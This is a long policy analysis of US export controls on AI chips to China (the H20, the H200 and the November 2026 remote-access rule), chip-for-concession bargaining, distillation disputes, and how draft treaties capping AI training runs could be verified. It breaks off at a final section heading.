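BIS judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

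The first rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections on two of its best chips and renaming them the A800 and H800. A year later BIS closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), which requires a licence for any chip that scores 4,800 or more, however slow its connections. Some weaker chips also need a licence if they have a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a Chinese company could have replaced each large chip with several small, dense ones.

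Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the new limits. It has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, and would have needed a licence if its score had reached 2,400 or its density 3.2. But the limits didn't cover how fast a chip can read from its memory, and the H20 does this almost as fast as the H200.

### How many H20s replace an H200

| Published specification | H20 | H200 | H200 divided by H20 |
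|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 990 trillion | 6.7 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 6.7 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Memory size, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |

To match the training power of 10,000 H200s, a Chinese company would need about 67,000 H20s. This estimate compares the chips' arithmetic speed, which usually limits training because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The H20s would draw roughly 27 megawatts at full load, compared with 7 for the H200s. The company would actually need more than 67,000, because it would lose more time passing data among so many chips.

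The answer changes when the company runs a finished model. To write each new fragment of text, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. If the model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H200 can do this about 69 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 is therefore only slightly slower for a single user, and 12,000 H20s would do the work of 10,000 H200s.

However, companies usually serve many users at once. The chip then reads the parameters once for all of them, but each request adds more arithmetic. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H200 at about 206. As the service gets busier, the ratio moves back towards 6.7, although long conversations favour the H20 because the chip must also read each user's earlier text from memory.

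The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch but works well for much of the work that follows. That includes part of what developers now call training, since they improve models by having them write millions of trial answers and rewarding the good ones.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first controls by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which Beijing draws on civilian companies and universities for defence work. The Biden administration added controls on high-speed memory and chipmaking machines in December 2024. A month later, in its last days, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world.

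The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not replace the rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Three months later it reversed the decision. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued against such sales, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 and R1 models largely on American chips, mostly H800s and H20s. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned whether the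 chips contained tracking features and discouraged companies from buying them, so Nvidia sold few.

### Rare earths and the truce

Beijing found its own leverage in the same months. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in car motors, drones and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

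American officials negotiated for the magnets in Geneva and London. Early that summer Washington lifted restrictions it had just imposed on chip-design software and jet engine parts, and China resumed shipments. When Washington reversed the H20 ban in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the deal over magnets, and Bessent said the United States had used the H20 in bargaining. White House officials had previously said it was not up for negotiation.

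In late September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. On October 9 China announced much wider rare earth controls, which would have required foreign manufacturers to seek Beijing's permission to export goods containing even traces of Chinese material. American chip controls already worked in a similar way. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan three weeks later, they agreed to a one-year truce under which China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the blacklist rule and reduced tariffs. China did not repeal the controls it had imposed in April.

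The tariff truce and China's suspension were both due to expire on November 10, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Ng reports that the two governments have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027, and agreed on a framework for reducing $30 billion in tariffs. The short extension lets Beijing threaten the magnet supply again within weeks.

Both countries are trying to make themselves harder to threaten, but their leverage works differently. A car company uses up its magnets and needs more the next month, so China can do damage quickly by stopping the supply. The United States can refuse to sell new chips, but that will hurt a Chinese company only gradually, because the chips it already has keep working for years.

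### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far better training chip than the H20, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the 21,000 limit to fit it. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and still faces a presumption of denial.

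The exporter must certify that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers or delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before each shipment leaves. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. It could not tax the sale to China because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them.

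Beijing was slow to let the chips in. Kessler told Congress in July that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month, analysts interviewed in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries followed in August. Each buyer had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

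Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 25 and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company gave no reason. By then several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

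These figures are hard to reconcile. In late 2025, Reuters gave a price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Either nobody had yet paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate is too high.

### The Nvidia affair and the November rule

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China. He resigned on November 12, 2026, over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Stan (2026) writes in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that news organisations reported suspicions that the woman was a Chinese government agent, which Beijing denied. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that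 the details of the affair were unclear.

The affair mattered for chip policy because Megaspeed was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating the company since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed said it took its duty to obey the export rules "extremely seriously". None of the reports shows that the relationship influenced the H20 or H200 decisions, and Huang had an obvious commercial reason to want both. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz 2026) describes an "11-day resignation" and calls Huang Nvidia's chief executive, so he seems to have returned in late November. Members of Congress were due to question him on December 1 about the affair and the export controls.

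The scandal drew attention to how the Commerce Department enforced its rules. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), drawing on CNN's reporting, says that Bessent challenged Lutnick at a meeting in the White House Situation Room in early November. A new rule appeared on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent was therefore negotiating with Beijing about AI accidents while his department tightened the chip controls.

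The rule closed a gap that was older than the controls. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent access to the same chip in Malaysia.

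Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). As a deadline on minerals approached, Beijing promised "necessary measures", Stan wrote in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

### The rules in force in December 2026

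The November rule took effect on the day of the summit. It left the H200 policy in place, so the main rules are now as follows.

| Sale or service | American rule |
|---|---|
| H200s and weaker controlled chips, to users in China | BIS may grant a licence case by case, on the January conditions |
| Stronger chips, to users in China | Presumption of denial |
| Controlled chips, to Chinese companies' sites in other countries | Presumption of denial |
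| Chips for a data centre in any country that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required; centres that already do this have 90 days to get one |
| Controlled chips, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence required, with an exception for qualifying American companies |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two further changes. BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the parameters of AI models. It also made it harder for foreign factories to argue that an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. The second change matters because investigators found in 2024 that TSMC, through another customer, had unknowingly made chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

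The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s, or some 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting the work among several sites. But systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is both a social media company and a large AI developer. It could run recommendations on a set of chips by day and train a language model on them at night, and BIS would struggle to find out.

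The rules for China are hard to reconcile with those for other countries. Washington will consider letting ByteDance own 100,000 H200s in China, where American officials could not switch them off, but the company needs special permission to use 760 of them in Malaysia, where the data centre's owner could cut off access in minutes. The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the Chinese arrangement and nothing on the Malaysian one.

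### What has been traded for what

| Date | What Washington gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Lower tariffs, chip-design software, permission to sell the H20 | Lower Chinese tariffs and renewed shipments of magnets |
| August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | 15% of Nvidia's revenue from them |
| October 2025 | Lower tariffs and a year's suspension of the blacklist rule | A year's suspension of China's October rare earth controls |
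| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | 25% of the proceeds |
| September 2026 | Agreement to set up an AI incident channel | The same agreement from China |

Washington has relaxed export controls in exchange for minerals and trade terms, and twice in exchange for money from an American company. In those two cases, neither government announced any concession from Beijing. Those were poor bargains for Washington if chips are as valuable to China as supporters of the controls believe.

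US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the September talks on AI incidents excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else. The published results of the September and November summits do not link chips to AI safety either. Officials could have reached a private understanding, but each government would have had a reason to mention it. Washington could have used it to defend the H200 sales at home, and Beijing to show that it had won something.

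The H200 licence conditions come closest to such an exchange. A Chinese company gets chips if it promises to screen its customers and keep out forbidden users. But it makes that promise to its supplier, and Beijing is not a party to it. The promise also concerns who may use the chips rather than how anyone tests or controls the models.

### Training on American models' answers

A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips can save some work by distillation, which here means training its own model on an American model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the competitor's terms of service usually forbid.

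The accusation three US agencies made against six Chinese companies in September 2026 followed complaints from the American developers. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic can see which accounts sent the questions, so it has better evidence than an outsider comparing two models' answers. A Chinese model calling itself Claude is weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. But Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, and it has not published records that would let others check the count.

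Beijing calls the charge groundless. Chinese commentators add that American laboratories trained their models on other people's books and articles without permission. Much of the industry did this, though it does not excuse the use of false accounts. It is unclear whether distillation breaks any law, because American courts have not established that anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers.

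Chip controls do little to stop the copying itself. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) each, they would total 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them once would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which a company with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed could do in about 80 minutes. The chip shortage still matters for building the underlying model and for running it for millions of customers, each of which takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computing.

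Distillation therefore weakens the controls without making them useless. A Chinese promise to stop it would be worth something to Washington, and the American companies could partly check compliance from their own account records. Neither government has publicly proposed trading such a promise for chips.

### Whether to trade the controls for safety commitments

The value of the controls in a bargain depends partly on how many chips China can get without American permission. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s legally that year, which together could do about as much arithmetic for training as 150,000 H200s. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s, which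 do arithmetic as fast as H200s, smuggling may have added about as much training power as the legal sales.

Chinese factories are the other source. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, each does about four fifths as much arithmetic as an H200, so together they would equal some 470,000 H200s, fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong.

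#### The case for never trading them

Critics of chip sales regard computing power as America's clearest advantage over China and think no promise would justify giving it away. China can secretly break a promise on AI safety, and it would still have the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The IFP adds that Washington has repeatedly updated its controls too late, letting Chinese companies stock up on each new chip.

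The estimates mostly support these critics. Smugglers supply far fewer chips than open sales could, so leaky controls still make a difference. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and lack high-speed memory.

The export controls, which critics often call "leverage", give Washington bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them. Otherwise, Beijing has no reason to offer anything in return. Even if Washington never relaxes them, the controls would still slow China's AI companies, which may be reason enough to keep them. They will probably become less useful in bargaining as Chinese chip factories improve.

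#### The case for relaxing them in exchange for commitments

A limit on training advanced models would deprive China of a chance to catch up, so Washington would have to offer something valuable in return. It has little else to offer that bears as directly on AI as looser chip export controls. Supporters of a trade also argue that Washington has already allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and could just as well ask for safety commitments instead.

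Washington cannot recall chips once it has delivered them, but it could reduce the risk by delivering in instalments. For example, it could release 600,000 H200s in six equal batches, each after inspectors had confirmed that China was complying. If China broke the agreement after the third batch, it would keep 300,000 chips, which can perform about as many training calculations per second as two million H20s. The loss would matter most just after the breach and would shrink over several years as the chips aged.

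Remote access to chips would be a safer concession. The United States could license data centres in third countries to serve Chinese companies, and withdraw the licences if Beijing broke its commitments. The November rule gives Washington the legal means. But a foreign operator could monitor how much computing power the companies used and cut off their access, so they would not put sensitive work there. Beijing might well decide that such access was worth little.

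It is also unclear whether Beijing wants H200s enough to accept a limit on AI in exchange. According to Reuters, it has left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong, and smuggling gives Chinese companies another source. Beijing may be holding out for better chips or for chipmaking machines. The machines would be the worst thing to trade, because a factory could use them to make chips for a decade or more after an agreement collapsed.

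#### The case for keeping the two subjects apart

A warning about a runaway AI agent benefits both countries, so neither should have to make concessions to get it. If American negotiators offered chips in exchange for an incident channel, they would give Beijing a reason to stop answering whenever the Commerce Department issued a new rule. By excluding chips in September 2026, Greer kept out a dispute that had taken up part of the Geneva meeting in 2024.

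The Shenzhen summit offers limited support for this approach. The two presidents met on schedule despite the new chip rule, but the trade truce gave both of them other reasons to meet. The separation also exists mainly on the agenda, because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI.

Negotiating export controls separately is the best approach for agreements on incident warnings and probably for exchanging safety tests. Neither requires either country to give up chips, so smuggling and Huawei's output hardly affect the argument. Separate negotiations would not be enough for a treaty that limited training, because China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage in computing power along with the limit.

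#### Beijing's case against the controls

Chinese officials say the controls show that Washington talks about shared risks while trying to hold China back. They also say the controls will fail because they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The first complaint has some force, since the Commerce Department announced new restrictions as Trump was leaving for Shenzhen. But Beijing also restricts exports to gain leverage. It cut off magnet exports in a tariff dispute, so it cannot easily claim that export controls are always a sign of bad faith.

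The second argument is partly right. Before 2022 Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. The controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise, and by August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James. But the Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it was seeking self-sufficiency anyway. It also kept restricting imports of the H200 after Washington allowed them. This weakens Kessler's case for selling too, because Beijing does not intend to let its companies stay dependent on American technology.

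China has better reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of a bargain over chips. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, allowed the much better H200 and then restricted the overseas data centres that Chinese companies relied on. If Beijing accepted a limit on training in return for several years of chips, a future president could stop the supply by changing a licensing policy, without a vote in Congress.

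## Draft treaties to limit advanced AI and how compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a treaty to limit the training of AI models, but researchers outside government have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a long draft with commentary, in which the United States and China lead and other countries join.

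Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, whereas the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they repeated this in the version they published in July 2026.

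### What the MIRI draft would ban

Governments would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who could examine the code and the training data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

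The ceiling is low compared with existing models. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review other proposals for regulating or capping training in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and find starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But people could keep using the models they already have, so the agreement would hold AI near its current level.

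Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a registered building. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them. Inspectors would also monitor the chip factories.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it bans the design of more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specific uses. American courts might object to these bans. The US government treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

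A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system, and each could veto its decisions. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and all members would have promised in advance not to treat this as aggression. The United States and China would not accept such an attack, whatever they had signed, though a small country might have to. Between the two of them, the effective penalty for cheating is therefore that the other side stops complying too.

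### How long a banned run would take

The limit on unregistered chips is meant to make the training limit enforceable. It works if nobody can finish a banned training run on a group of chips small enough to escape registration.

At its peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that peak. Sixteen H100s then perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 158 million seconds, or about five years. With 100,000 chips, they would take about seven hours.

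| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Becoming difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

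Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. With either figure, the draft's two limits are reasonably consistent for small numbers of chips. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could exceed the approval threshold within weeks, but Scher and colleagues consider models of that size harmless.

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying because a government could buy that many H100s for about $31 million at 2025 prices, run them on less than a megawatt before cooling, and finish a banned run in a month. It could also spread chips across a hundred sites with 16 each, which would keep every site below the registration limit. Together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, though they would be much slower over ordinary internet connections. The draft treats chips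 that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and bans research into training across scattered sites, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

Large sites are easy to find, but occasional visits would not be enough to check compliance. An operator with 100,000 chips could complete a banned training run overnight, so inspectors would have to monitor these sites continuously.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

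Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP *t* years after the treaty began would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start. That is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years.

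To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the governments would have to divide the limit by three every year. In a little over four years, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²², the size below which the draft requires no approval. Better methods would also shorten the five-year wait for someone cheating with 16 chips. That person would finish soonest by leaving the chips idle for about 18 months and then starting with the improved methods, finishing roughly two and a half years after the treaty took effect.

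Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, according to the same research. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

This is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict research as well as hardware, although they call this "normally a bad idea". They are right that a computing limit would not last long without limits on research. But the research ban has become harder to enforce since they wrote it. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research much. By July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel had found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, as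 Tanner and colleagues report. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A government could therefore break the research ban using permitted models on registered chips. Inspectors would have to look at what people were asking those models to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring how long a chip has been running.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start by counting chips at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory. Their sales records would show where most of the world's AI chips went. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation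 Treaty.

The count would be least reliable in China, which has its own chip factories and a large black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into the country. Even 100,000 uncounted chips could complete a banned training run in seven hours, so inspectors would also have to search for chips directly.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Each H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines and detect the waste heat, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips this way. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors would visit smelters too.

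Below that size, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews with suppliers and technicians, and police work against smugglers. Under the MIRI timetable, governments would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take two years, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline. The first-day target is realistic only if both countries do most of the searching before they sign.

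### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The operator would declare what each group of chips had computed, and inspectors would rerun random samples of that work on equipment they trusted. If the results differed, the declaration would be suspect.

Inspectors can have a good chance of catching cheating with a modest number of checks. Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1% of them, enough for a banned run in a month, and disguises the work in its declarations. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen pieces of the declared work, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)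 discusses several complications. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different runs, operators can do work twice, and someone may have built a hidden weakness into the equipment.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. In 2025, training needed much faster links than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Newer training methods make the two harder to separate, because chips that generate a model's trial answers during training do much the same work as chips that serve customers.

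Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring devices attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation. Some of the devices do not exist yet, and engineers have not tested others against a determined attacker.

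Methods that depend on people could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes and incident reporting as highly feasible within a year. Chips that can securely report or restrict their own use would take longer. The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to make them secure against a capable government, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. They think engineers could then modify existing chips in another one to two years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

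Switching off chips could easily cost more than inspecting them. Customers paid roughly $2 an hour to rent an H100 in 2025. At that price, switching off 100,000 of them would cost their owner $4.8 million a day. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends over €150 million a year to monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate might need several times that budget, which is still far less than the price of one large data centre.

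Both countries would worry about spying, because an inspector who can read training code can also learn from it. Under the draft, inspectors could not carry storage devices out of the building, and the owner would log what they looked at, but these rules would not stop a good engineer from remembering what they had read.

#### People who might talk

Relatively few people know how to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical. Inspectors could interview these staff, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Foreign intelligence agencies would also notice if 50 well-known researchers left their jobs in the same month and stopped answering email.

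The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and voids any contract that forbids reporting a violation. This would work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution for espionage. Scher and Thiergart therefore want reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Even a small chance of a leak would make it riskier for a government to use a large team to cheat.

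### Whether China could cheat

American critics of such a treaty usually object that China would sign it and cheat, and China could hide some violations. The ratings below are rough judgements, based partly on MIRI's assessment of which search methods work at each size.

| Way of cheating | Chance of discovery | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A banned run in a registered data centre | High | Inspectors, repeated calculations, power readings |
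| A hidden site with 10,000 chips or more | High | Electricity supply, waste heat, gaps in sales records |
| A hidden site with about 1,000 chips | Uncertain | Suppliers, technicians, informers |
| Many small sites working together | Uncertain | Network traffic, chip purchases, informers |
| A few researchers inventing better algorithms | Low | Interviews, defectors |

Verification mainly needs to prevent China from hiding a violation large enough to change the balance of power. A secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model less capable than many that anyone can already download, unless the methods had improved. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a greater threat, but it would take nearly ten months on 10,000 H100 chips, or eight years on 1,000, so verification can probably catch it in time.

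If Chinese researchers secretly found a way to cut the computing needed to one-ninth, the 1,000-chip site could do in 11 months what would otherwise take eight years. Verification therefore becomes less trustworthy each year that secret research continues, and even less so if AI models do the research.

MIRI's draft also has a flaw that would make cheating easier. Either country could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. Because the draft's council has only two members, the simplest remedy would be to drop the vote and give each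 country the right to a few inspections a year.

China would have at least as much reason to fear American cheating. America has so much more computing power that if each country hid 1% of its chips, America's secret project would be about five times as large as China's. China would also have to trust the US government to control several private companies with a strong interest in continuing to develop advanced AI.

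#### Leaving openly

A government that wanted to build a forbidden model might withdraw from the treaty rather than violate it. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Neither the US nor China seems likely to agree to this, or to comply if it did.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built. If a country outside the treaty suddenly started building, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke also found that none of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties reviewed set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Finke proposes a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would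 define the conditions for raising the limit. The danger is that developers would spend the last months of that period stockpiling chips and preparing enormous training runs.

The location of the chips probably matters more than the notice period. If China expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP the same day, but one of 10²⁷ would take almost ten months, giving the United States that long to respond. Scher and colleagues mention that each side could gain more security from switches that would let it permanently disable the other's clusters, or from putting data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The switches would also let each government cripple the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

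### Threats of sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another build an AI that gave it permanent dominance. A rival would spy on the project, sabotage it quietly, attack its power supply or computers, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They expect this threat to deter both sides from trying, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

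Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a treaty without verification as "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The criticism is fair, but their own plan needs much of the same information that verification would provide. A government can't threaten a project it hasn't found, and it needs to know how close the project is to success. They also see a role for inspections and for tracking chips.

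Deterrence is also a poor fit for a technology that improves gradually. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but no single training run would clearly mark the moment to attack, so a government could strike an ordinary commercial project too early or wait too long. After an unexplained failure in a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a runaway AI agent or American sabotage. An incident channel would help only if they believed what the US told them through it.

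Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. If so, a written limit would be one of those measures, because each side would know in advance what the other would not tolerate.

### A treaty that waits for danger

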